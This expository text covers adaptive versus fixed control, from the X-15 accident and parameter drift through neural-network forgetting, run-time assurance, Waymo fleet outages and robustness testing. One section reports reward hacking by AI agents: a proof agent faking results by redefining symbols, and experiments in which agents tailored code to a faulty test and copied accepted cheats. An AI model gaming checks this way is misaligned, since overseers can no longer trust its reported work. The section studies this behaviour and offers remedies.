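Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They took the order of events from the radio transcript and stated that no flight recording was available, although Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the altitude, attitude, tail position and gain. The simulation represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path and spun, and its gain oscillated. It didn't recover from the spin, although Adams had. In a later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA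 X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the three wrote more cautiously that the interaction between the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern adaptive controller, which completed the simulated flight with the same fault. It calculates how much of the error comes from actuators that have reached their limits, and adapts only to the rest. This addresses a weakness of the MH-96. But they go too far when they conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. They tested it against a fault they had assumed, and the electrical noise seems to have caused harm mainly by lowering the gain and switching off the rockets.

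Slides on the X-15 3-65 accident by Barshi and colleagues, with Orr as a contributor, list the adaptive gain design as a contributing factor because it allowed a failure in the controller to interfere with the pilot's control. They put the main blame on untested experimental equipment and on the failure to warn the pilot, Adams, that his controls and instruments might be faulty. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data, along with analysis and simulation of the controller, to examine failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments that affected both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions. It also blames oversights in the design of the interface between pilot and machine.

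The MH-96's high gains led to oscillations during development, before it flew. Structural filters keep the tail's vibrations out of the control loop, but they also delay the signal, and a delayed correction can sustain an oscillation even at constant gain. NASA reports that the MH-96 needed an exceptionally strong filter because its gains were so much higher than those of the fixed system. The extra delay caused the oscillations, and engineers had to lower the whole range of gains to control them. Adaptation didn't start the accident, but Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to oscillations that the MH-96 induced, and note that it was known to oscillate at or near maximum gain.

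A fixed gain would probably have prevented the final oscillation. The MH-96 had backup channels with a fixed gain. NASA describes this gain as adequate for emergencies throughout the flight range and low enough to avoid instability in dense air. Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have avoided the oscillation by switching the MH-96 off. It's much less clear that a fixed gain would have prevented the spin, because the noise also affected Adams's instruments. Thompson and Welsh recommended that designers use a fixed gain, or a few scheduled ones, unless adaptation offers a distinct advantage.

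### When good control produces bad estimates

The MH-96 didn't estimate anything about the aircraft, but controllers that do can go wrong in a similar way. In the running example, good control keeps y small, so each new estimate of a has a large error, w(t)/y(t). If the gusts are random, these errors only slow learning, but a steady crosswind is more dangerous.

Suppose the wind pushes with w = 1 at every step and k equals a. The error settles at 1 and stops changing. The system then estimates a by subtracting its correction, −k·y, from the new error and dividing by the old one:

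(y + k·y)/y = k + 1

The estimate is always one more than the current k, whatever a is. If the system moves k a tenth of the way towards the latest estimate at each step, k drifts upwards. In this calculation, the wind drops to zero for one step after step 20.

| Step | k − a | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 1.42 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 0.35 |
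| 22 | 1.39 | 2.13 |
| 24 | 1.11 | 3.53 |
| 26 | 0.89 | 4.03 |

The mismatch passes 1 at step 11, and from then on any disturbance would grow. The learner still appears to be improving for 20 steps, because a higher k resists a steady push better. A momentary lull is then enough to set off swings four times as large as the original error. With k fixed at a, the error would never have exceeded 1 in the same wind. The large swings contain good evidence about a, so they bring k back down, and then the drift can begin again. Engineers call these episodes bursting.

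Recursive least squares also drifts, though more slowly as its data accumulate. In a steady wind, its mismatch passes 1 when the total weight S has grown about 2.7-fold. A system that chooses among stored controllers can also switch to the wrong one. If a is 1.5 and the system is correctly using k = 1.5, the model that assumes a = 2.5 predicts the steady error perfectly, so the system wrongly switches to k = 2.5. It goes no further because at that setting the error starts to alternate and the next model no longer fits.

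### Persistent excitation

The obvious repair is to estimate the push as well as a. The system then looks for two numbers, a and c, that satisfy

y(t+1) − u(t) = a·y(t) + c

If y never changes, every step gives the same equation, and infinitely many pairs fit it. The data have to vary, and keep varying, for the system to tell a from c. This requirement is called persistent excitation. Let φ(t) be the list of quantities that multiply the unknowns, here y(t) and 1. The data are persistently exciting if there is some window length N and some α above zero such that, for every starting time,

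the sum of φ(t)·φ(t)ᵀ over the next N steps is at least α·I

where I is the identity matrix. In plain terms, every window must contain some evidence about every combination of the unknowns. For a and c, this means that the variance of y must stay above some minimum in every window.

The controller is meanwhile trying to reduce that variance. If the random part of the wind has variance σ², the system needs about n steps to learn a to within ε, where

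n × (variance of y) = σ²/ε²

With σ = 0.1 and perfect control, y has a variance of 0.01, and learning a to within 0.1 takes about 100 steps. Small random test movements that raise the variance to 0.1 cut this to about 10 steps, but they also make the car weave about three times as far from side to side. They are therefore easier to justify on an empty road than beside a lorry.

Without enough variation in its data, an adaptive system can have high confidence in a wrong estimate of a quantity that matters later. For example, one method estimated that a slippery floor had good grip. A fixed controller avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on such an estimate.

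Deliberately forgetting old evidence can also make a system less robust. A system can track a changing value of a by multiplying S by, say, 0.95 at every step, so that old evidence fades. But if the car then drives for 100 steps in still air, with almost no error, an S of 100 shrinks to about 0.6. When a gust then pushes the car 1 unit off centre, the next measurement gets about 63% of the weight in the new estimate, so one noisy step can overwrite most of what the system had learned. A simple precaution is to forget only when new evidence arrives to replace the old.

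### Dynamics that the model leaves out

A learner can also fail because its model has the wrong form. Suppose that every correction in the running example arrives one step late:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) − k·y(t−1) + w(t)

Treating an estimate as the truth is risky even when the estimate is correct. With a = 1.2, any fixed k between 0.2 and 1 keeps the error bounded. But a system that has an exact estimate of a but doesn't account for the delay sets k to 1.2, and the error grows without limit.

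In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed how serious this problem was for the adaptive controllers of the time. Those controllers came with proofs of stability, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the general form of the process. Rohrs and his co-authors took a simple process and added a fast, heavily damped component that the controller's model lacked:

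2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

In this notation, s + 1 describes a response that takes about a second, and the second fraction describes one that is many times faster. The controller was supposed to make the process respond at three times its natural speed, which needs a feedback gain of about 1. Any fixed gain up to about 17 would have been stable, so a designer using a fixed rule would have had a wide margin for error. But with a constant command and a small disturbance at 16.1 radians per second, the adaptive controller's gain drifted upwards until the system became unstable. At that frequency, the hidden component delays the signal just enough that corrections push the process in the wrong direction.

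The counterexamples started a long dispute and led to several remedies. A dead zone stops learning when the prediction error is small enough for an ordinary disturbance to explain. In the crosswind example, the error never exceeds 1 before the lull, so a dead zone of 1 would have prevented the drift. Projection keeps the estimate within a range that the designers consider possible. If they know that a lies in an interval less than 1 wide, keeping k in that interval keeps the mismatch below 1. Leakage constantly pulls the estimate back towards a default value.

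Each remedy has a drawback. A dead zone leaves small mismatches uncorrected, and leakage pulls the estimate away from the truth even when the data are good. The remedies also need the same kind of prior knowledge as a fixed robust rule. If gusts reach 1.5, a dead zone of 1 lets the drift resume, and if the parameter *a* leaves its assumed range, projection prevents the system from following it. Designers can make a learner safer by restricting what it can learn, but the range of changes it can handle then shrinks towards that of a fixed rule.

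### Networks that forget, and networks that stop learning

New training can overwrite a neural network's old abilities. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

Adapting to a new condition can worsen performance in an old one even when one set of weights would suit both. Suppose a network has two weights, p and q. On dry roads its output is p + q, which should be 2, and on ice its output is p alone, which should be 3. Training on dry roads gives p = 1 and q = 1. Further training on ice raises p to 3 but leaves q unchanged, because q has no effect on ice. The dry-road output is now 4 instead of 2. The weights p = 3 and q = −1 would be right for both conditions, but the ice data contain no information about what q should be.

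Replay, the most direct remedy, mixes stored dry-road data into the ice training and finds the correct p and q in this example. Another approach penalises changes to weights that mattered before. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a well-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. If the penalty is equal on p and q and as strong as the pull of the new data, training in the example ends at p = 2 and q = 1, which leaves the network wrong by 1 in both conditions. The penalty protects each weight separately, although the dry-road data constrain only their sum. Replay works better here, but it requires storing data from every condition the network must still handle.

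Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, an effect researchers call loss of plasticity. In 2023, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of image. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. One cause involves a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training pushes the input below zero for every image, the unit contributes nothing and receives no training signal, so ordinary training can't revive it. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random values. This restores the ability to learn but doesn't protect old skills.

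Neither problem can occur in a network whose weights stay fixed after deployment, such as the controllers in RMA and LocoFormer, but those weights also can't improve with experience.

### Adapting without correct answers

A deployed camera system rarely learns whether its answers were right. Test-time adaptation lets it adjust anyway, using unlabelled images from its new surroundings. Tent, which Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021, adjusts a few of the network's settings to make its predictions more confident. It measures confidence by entropy. If the network gives ice a probability p and dry road 1 − p, the entropy is

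−p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

The entropy is 0.69 when p is one half and zero when the network is certain. Mild fog may make the network less certain while leaving most of its answers correct, and more confidence then helps. But entropy doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so a network that calls every road dry with complete certainty gets a perfect score. Once the network starts to favour one answer, each adjustment can strengthen the bias, and after a long enough run it may give the same answer to every input.

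Adaptation can also fail when a batch of images mixes different conditions. Many networks subtract the batch's average brightness, or a similar average of internal signals, from each image. If every image is foggy and the average is 0.8, subtracting 0.8 removes the effect of the fog. If half the images are foggy and average 0.8, and the other half are taken at night and average 0.2, the network subtracts 0.5, which leaves the foggy images too bright by 0.3 and the night images too dark by 0.3. In 2023, Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues found that mixed conditions, very small batches and an uneven mix of categories could all make this kind of adaptation fail. Their remedy ignores images that would cause unusually large adjustments, and resets the network when it shows signs of collapse.

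Also in 2023, Ori Press and colleagues tested how long such remedies last, using streams of images whose distortions kept changing. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to resist collapse, eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. Restoring the original weights every 1,000 steps worked at least as well as the best of them. Resetting limits how long a mistake can last, but it also discards useful adjustments. If each stretch between resets counts as one task instance, the system is responsive rather than adaptive.

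### Learning from the results of one's own actions

A learner's choices determine what data it collects next, so a mistake can persist indefinitely. Suppose a car has an accurate estimate of the travel time on its usual route and tries a new one that is 2 minutes faster on average, with trip times that vary by a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The new route has a 42% chance of being slower on the first trip. If the car then returns to its usual route for good, it collects no more data that could correct its estimate of the new one. If it instead overrates a route, it keeps using that route, and the additional trips correct the estimate. The learner therefore tends to underrate the options it has stopped trying. Occasionally retrying them fixes this, but some of those trips will be on routes that really are worse.

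A system that trains on its own behaviour can also gradually become less varied. For example, a fleet might learn a distribution of following distances from 100 recordings of human drivers, drive accordingly, and then repeatedly retrain on 100 recordings of its own driving. The variance of 100 recordings around their own average is, on average, 1% smaller than the true variance. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the original, and unusual but necessary distances become rare in the data. If half the recordings in every round come from the original human drivers, the variance stays within a few per cent of its starting value. A fleet that never retrained would keep all its original variety, though its driving might slowly go out of date.

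### Agents that learn to cheat

Software agents often learn from whatever passed an automatic check, so they can learn to exploit flaws in the check. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that wrote mathematical proofs for a computer to verify. One agent discovered that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, without changing its text. It saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The platform also added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

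*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, most of them with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

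Vaid then gave agents a second problem, with no teammates' work to look at. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Both groups solved the two problems in one conversation, so the first was still in their input. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so little of the harmful lesson carried over through the notes. In the poker test described earlier, notes did worse than a full history, so neither kind of memory is safer in general.

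An agent that started each problem afresh would have escaped most of this carry-over, but it still wouldn't have been honest, because the remaining 32% had a different cause. In another experiment, merely telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. The effect of exposure to cheating doesn't always carry over either. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was marked as accepted, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Perhaps agents carry cheating over to new tasks more because they saw it accepted than because they saw an example of it.

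Correcting the record afterwards, by including a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance, reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats still cheated. A rejected cheat still contains code that passes the faulty test, so the agent learns the method from it. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop this.

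Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The model also matters a lot. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

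## How are the three approaches combined in one system?

Most machines combine the approaches, because each one suits a different size and speed of change. In a self-driving car, a fixed steering rule corrects for gusts many times a second. When the car recognises snow, it switches to a more cautious driving mode that its designers prepared. Over weeks or months, the company learns which situations cause trouble and changes the software.

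Bossens and colleagues describe robots in a team as having a control cycle that picks each action, a learning cycle that periodically updates the policy, and an optional third cycle that checks whether anything has changed. They list combining change detection with trial-and-error learning among the field's unsolved problems.

Engineers often write the middle layer, the stored responses, as a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that the robot rechecks continually. A delivery robot's tree might tell it to take the main corridor, to use the side corridor if the main one is blocked, and to stop and call for help if both are. For *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies of such trees and surveyed and interviewed specialists. They found that ordinary trees aren't enough when a robot has to learn, reason under uncertainty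 or restructure its behaviour while running. Researchers have developed several extensions, but none covers all these needs.

### Why the layers need different speeds

Two layers that respond to the same error can undo each other's work. Suppose a car drifts off centre, and one part of its software adjusts the steering while another adjusts the estimate of where the lane is. They remove fractions α and β of the error at every step, so that

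y(t+1) = (1 − α − β)·y(t)

If α and β are both 1.2, either part works well alone, overshooting slightly and leaving only −0.2 times the old error. Together they leave −1.4 times the old error, so an error of 1 becomes −1.4, then 1.96, then −2.74, even though neither part is faulty.

Slowing one of them down solves the problem. With β = 0.05, the factor is −0.25 and the error soon disappears. But if the fast one fails, the slow one alone needs 14 steps to halve an error.

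Running the layers at different speeds also makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement. If a robot tries two stored gaits for ten seconds each while a learning algorithm keeps adjusting the motor settings, the second gait may score higher only because the settings were better by then. Engineers therefore usually let a fast layer settle before a slower one evaluates the result. Rapid motor adaptation separates speeds in a similar way: the robot chooses actions much more often than it updates its estimate of the conditions.

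A good fast layer can hide a problem from the slower ones. If a motor weakens and the fixed rule compensates by driving it harder, the error stays small until the motor reaches its limit. The X-15-3's controller similarly masked electronic faults from its pilots. The slower layers should therefore monitor how much correction the fast layer is applying as well as the remaining error.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

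Some combinations exist mainly for safety. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex to let engineers replace control software in a running system without risking an accident. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a much simpler, thoroughly verified controller stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller if the complex one is about to take the system into a state from which the simple one couldn't recover. Sha pointed to the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used control laws from the older 747. Aviation engineers now call such arrangements run-time assurance.

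The monitor needs only a description of the region from which the simple controller can recover. It needs no model of how the complex controller works, so that controller can be an unverified neural network.

In the running example, let a lie between 1 and 1.4 and let gusts never exceed 1. Suppose that the steering can't correct by more than 3 per step. The simple controller is the fixed rule with k = 1.2, up to that limit. When the error is y, the strongest possible correction leaves an error of at most

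1.4·y − 3 + 1

This is no larger than y as long as y is 5 or less, so the recoverable region ends at 5. Beyond that, a car with a = 1.4 in a steady wind drifts further away even at full correction.

The switching boundary has to lie inside this region, because the complex controller gets one more step before the monitor can act again. If the monitor measures only the car's position, the boundary must allow for the worst case, a full correction of 3 in the wrong direction. The next error could then be 1.4·y + 3 + 1, which stays within 5 only if y is 0.71 or less. A single gust can push the car further than that, so the simple controller would do much of the driving.

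A better monitor also checks the command before the car carries it out. It allows a command u if 1.4·y + u + 1 can't exceed 5:

| Error y | Commands the monitor allows |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any |
| 2 | Up to 1.2 away from the centre, or any correction towards it |
| 3 | At least 0.2 towards the centre |
| 4 | At least 1.6 towards the centre |
| 5 | The full 3 towards the centre |

The complex controller can now work throughout the recoverable region, as long as it steers the system back hard enough near the edge. This requires the monitor to have a reliable model for predicting the effect of each command.

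Caution about the conditions costs more. If corrections can't exceed U, gusts can't exceed W and the largest possible a is A, where A is above 1, the recoverable region ends at

(U − W)/(A − 1)

Raising A from 1.4 to 2 shrinks the region from 5 to 2. The monitor will then interrupt the complex controller in many situations that the controller could have handled. If the designers keep A at 1.4 but the real value is 2, the monitor may switch too late.

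For an aircraft with many variables, engineers can't work out by hand which states the simple controller can recover from. One method is to find a function V of the system's state that always decreases while the simple controller is in charge. The controller can then recover safely from any state where V is below some constant, provided that the whole region below that constant is within the physical limits. Engineers often choose V so that this region is an ellipsoid, which is easy to check but usually leaves out some recoverable states. Another method is to simulate the recovery on board, repeatedly, during the flight. With either method, the system needs hysteresis or a dwell time before it hands control back, or it may switch back and forth between controllers.

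### An F-16 that recovered by itself

F-16 fighters have used on-board prediction since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain and flies the manoeuvre if the path comes too close to the ground.

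On a training flight in 2016, a student pilot blacked out during a hard turn at about 17,000 feet, and the aircraft fell into a dive of about 55 degrees. The system took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The aircraft levelled out at roughly 4,400 feet. By then the student had woken up and was also pulling back on the stick.

We can roughly reproduce the loss of height. At that speed, a 5 g pull follows a circle with a radius of about 2.7 km, so levelling out from a 55-degree dive takes about 3,800 feet. The aircraft was descending at 900 feet per second, so a half-second delay before the pull adds 450 feet. The total, about 4,250 feet, is close to the actual loss, although the student's own pull should have reduced the loss somewhat.

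Each extra second of safety margin in that dive would have raised the switching point by about 900 feet. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that took over too early would interrupt ordinary flying. Pilots might then turn it off, which would be worse than a small margin.

A dependable fallback lets engineers change the complex part quickly, which was the original purpose of Simplex. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time.

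The arrangement requires a safe fallback. An aircraft can usually fall back on climbing, while cars mostly fall back on stopping. Stopping is safe in a quiet street but not on a level crossing, and it may not be safe when hundreds of cars do it at once.

### Fleets that learn while their cars don't

An operator with many identical cars can separate learning from driving. Each car's rule stays fixed on the road. The operator collects recordings from all the cars, works out what to change and installs the same update on every car. In the white paper's terms, each car is responsive during a trip and the fleet is adaptive.

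Rare events are much easier to learn about from a fleet than from a single car. Suppose a hazard occurs once every million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. One car meets the hazard about once every 20 years, while a fleet of 3,800 meets it about 190 times a year.

Checking is easier too. Engineers can run new software on old recordings, try it on a few cars and withdraw it if something goes wrong. If 3,800 cars each learned on their own, the operator would soon have to check 3,800 different rules that kept changing.

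But a car has to wait for the update, even if it met the problem itself. Any flaw in the shared software is also present in every car. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, states that 100% of the affected vehicles have the defect. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might be too deep, slowed down, but still drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where all 3,791 of its cars could drive. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

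Waymo's restrictions took effect within hours because they only kept the cars away from places where the company expected flooding, without teaching the cars anything about floods. The restrictions weren't always enough. The following month, Waymo paused its Atlanta service after cars encountered floodwater there, and Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that one car had to be recovered.

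### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Sometimes, though, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that the first traffic signals failed at about noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except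 where the power was still off.

Waymo blames the scale of the outage and its cars' caution at dark junctions. The sun set at about 5 p.m., which may also have made the junctions harder to interpret, but Waymo doesn't mention this. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which would have made contact with remote staff less reliable.

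Such a queue can appear suddenly, as an example with invented figures shows (Waymo hasn't published the rate of requests). In this example, 400 cars are in the dark area and the remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute. If each car drives for ten minutes between requests, the staff receive at most 40 a minute and keep up. If each car drives for five minutes, the cars would make 80 requests a minute without delays, which is too many. Only 60 cars can set off each minute, and each drives for five minutes, so 300 are moving and the other 100 are waiting. If each car drives for two minutes, 120 are moving and 280 are waiting, for almost five minutes each.

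Remote help therefore works well until demand reaches the staff's capacity, and then gets worse quickly. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car as independent.

### How bad was it?

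Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It had at first withheld the number as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Only 829 Waymo cars were in the area during those hours, so many of them stopped more than once, though an account of a city hearing published by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

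After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. But SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

### Which approach failed, and which repaired it?

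The responsive approach partly failed. The cars generally recognised dark signals, and the four-way-stop response mostly worked. The problem was the instruction to wait for confirmation, because the stored response did not account for how the wait depended on the number of other cars asking. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations early on, out of caution, and that they worked in smaller outages. By December 2025, the fleet was too large for them. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called it an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

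If the cars had followed a fixed rule to treat every dark signal as a four-way stop, without calling for help, they would have avoided the queue. This supports the white paper's claim that invariant systems save time. But the rule would also have removed the confirmations at junctions where a car was unsure, and nobody knows how many mistakes those prevented.

The fleet's operators first responded by taking the cars off the streets. Three days later, Waymo announced an update that would tell its cars about regional power cuts. By the end of January, it had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and staff could mark a whole region as blacked out. At the hearing in March, a Waymo manager said that cars in such a region no longer need to ask for help at dark signals, as ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*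 (2026) reports.

The repair was therefore adaptive at the level of the fleet, and people did the learning. Each car remains responsive, but its estimate of present conditions now includes the district-wide power outage, which its own cameras can't show. The alert is a form of change detection, and it monitors the whole fleet because no single car could detect that the remote staff were overloaded.

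Cars that learned on the road might have adapted sooner. After a few dozen confirmations that afternoon, a car could have learned that the answer was nearly always yes and stopped sending requests. But it would have dropped a safety check on unusually chaotic streets without anyone reviewing the decision.

### Later events in 2026

Waymo's cars caused new blockages after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when dozens of them got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The mayor wrote to the state that the cars had struggled with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians, according to Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026). A marker for power cuts doesn't help with crowds, but the underlying weakness was similar because many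 cars stopped in the same place at the same time.

Learning from the whole fleet didn't quickly solve freeway construction zones either. Waymo suspended its freeway service on 19 May. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents of cars entering closed construction areas, six in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco. The service later resumed, but on 11 November California barred Waymo from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state cited cars repeatedly entering construction zones despite corrective measures; in one incident, three cars entered the same closure. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets.

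A week later, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Several robotaxis couldn't get through and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). On 23 November, the company stopped the service at 4 a.m., before more storms arrived, and gave no date for resuming it (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Acting on a forecast avoids the delay that caused so much trouble in December. It also leaves passengers without a ride during the pause, so the fleet became less robust in completing trips even as it became more robust in keeping streets clear.

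## How is robustness to change tested, and how are systems that keep learning approved?

Even when testers agree on a measure, such as completed trips or clear streets, a lower score after a change is hard to interpret because the change may have made the task harder for every system.

### Judging a system against what was achievable

Suppose testers switch off the lights in one delivery robot's building, and the robot's success rate falls from 95% to 70%. They block a corridor in another robot's building, and that robot's success rate falls from 90% to 80%. The second robot seems more robust because its success rate fell by 10 percentage points instead of 25.

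The testers then train a specialist for each changed building, with the same sensors and motors as the robot under test. The specialist for the dark building succeeds in 72% of deliveries, and the specialist for the building with the blocked corridor succeeds in 98%. The first robot was therefore 2 points short of what was achievable, and the second was 18 points short.

A specialist's performance is a practical substitute for the best possible performance, and Liu and colleagues used specialists this way to judge LocoFormer. But a badly trained specialist makes the system under test look better than it is, so testers should use the best result anyone has achieved in the changed condition. Training specialists also takes a lot of resources, which limits how many conditions testers can cover with them.

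### Varying the size of the change

A basic test makes a change larger step by step and plots performance against its size, which shows the system's range of change.

The steps have to be small near the edge because, as Jensen and colleagues warn, systems built with machine learning can have performance "cliffs", where a slightly larger change causes a collapse. Even the running example has one, at the point where the mismatch between k and a reaches 1. Testers who tried only mismatches of 0.5 and 1.2 would know only that the cliff lay somewhere between them. They could then repeatedly test the midpoint of the remaining range. A mismatch of 0.85 passes, 1.025 fails and 0.94 passes, so three more tests place the cliff between 0.94 and 1.025.

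This shortcut works only if larger changes always do more harm. A car may cope with bumps that come slowly or quickly but shake badly at a rate in between. Changes such as worn tyres and a heavy load can also be harmless separately but dangerous together. Five conditions with six settings each have 7,776 combinations, so testers usually run most of them in simulation or pick a random sample.

### Following performance after a change

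Plotting performance over time shows how a system copes with one particular change. Testers can take several measures from the plot:

- depth of the drop: how far performance falls below its earlier level
- recovery time: how long performance takes to reach a stated acceptable level again
- final level: performance once it has settled
- total loss: the shortfall added up over a stated period
- return performance: performance when the old condition comes back

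These measures can rank the same two systems differently. Suppose two warehouse robots each move 100 parcels an hour until a new floor coating makes their wheels slip. One follows a fixed rule, drops to 70 parcels an hour and stays there. The other learns, moving 20 parcels in the first hour and 95 an hour after that. When the old floor is restored, the learning robot has partly forgotten how to drive on it and moves 60 parcels in the first hour.

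| Measure | Fixed rule | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop (parcels an hour) | 30 | 80 |
| Recovery time, if 65 an hour is acceptable | None | 1 hour |
| Recovery time, if 90 an hour is acceptable | Never recovers | 1 hour |
| Final level (parcels an hour) | 70 | 95 |
| Total loss over 2 hours (parcels) | 60 | 85 |
| Total loss over 8 hours (parcels) | 240 | 115 |
| First hour after the old floor returns (parcels) | 100 | 60 |

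The total losses are equal after three hours. Testers should choose the measure, the acceptable level and the period before the test, because choosing any of them after seeing the results can make either robot look better.

Existing tests use some of these measures. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for agents that plan and learn, measures performance immediately after a change, tracks how quickly the agent adjusts and then measures performance again. *NovPhy* (2023), based on the game Angry Birds, uses the pass rate on the last tasks as the final level. It also uses the area under the curve of pass rates, which is total loss expressed as a score. The area is convenient, but it can give the same score to a system that recovers quickly to a mediocre level and one that recovers slowly to an excellent level.

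### What DARPA's programme found

From 2019 to 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). When DARPA (2019) announced it, the programme's manager asked how an AI system would cope if the rules of chess changed mid-game, for example if the board became larger.

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten teams in SAIL-ON designed agents and six designed tests. A firewall between the two groups kept the changes secret from the agents' designers. In earlier research, the same people had often built both the agent and its test, so the changes weren't truly unexpected. SAIL-ON's tests included Monopoly, Angry Birds, a Minecraft-like world and image recognition. They covered eight types of change, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. For example,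 rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, or captured pieces might return to the board after a delay.

Each trial began with ordinary tasks. At an unannounced point, the testers introduced a change, and the agent had to signal when it noticed. They also ran a baseline, a good agent with no means of adapting, through the same tasks. Two scores compared the agents:

reaction performance = (agent's performance after the change)/(baseline's performance before it)

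task improvement = (agent's performance after)/(agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

If the baseline won 80% of games before the change and 40% after it, and the agent won 60% after it, the agent's reaction performance would be 0.75 and its task improvement 0.6. Reaction performance has the same problem as the dark building example, because 60% may be close to the best any agent could do in the new game. Task improvement avoids much of this problem by comparing the agent with the baseline under the new rules, but it depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline won nothing after the change, an agent that won 1% of its games would get a perfect task improvement score of 1.

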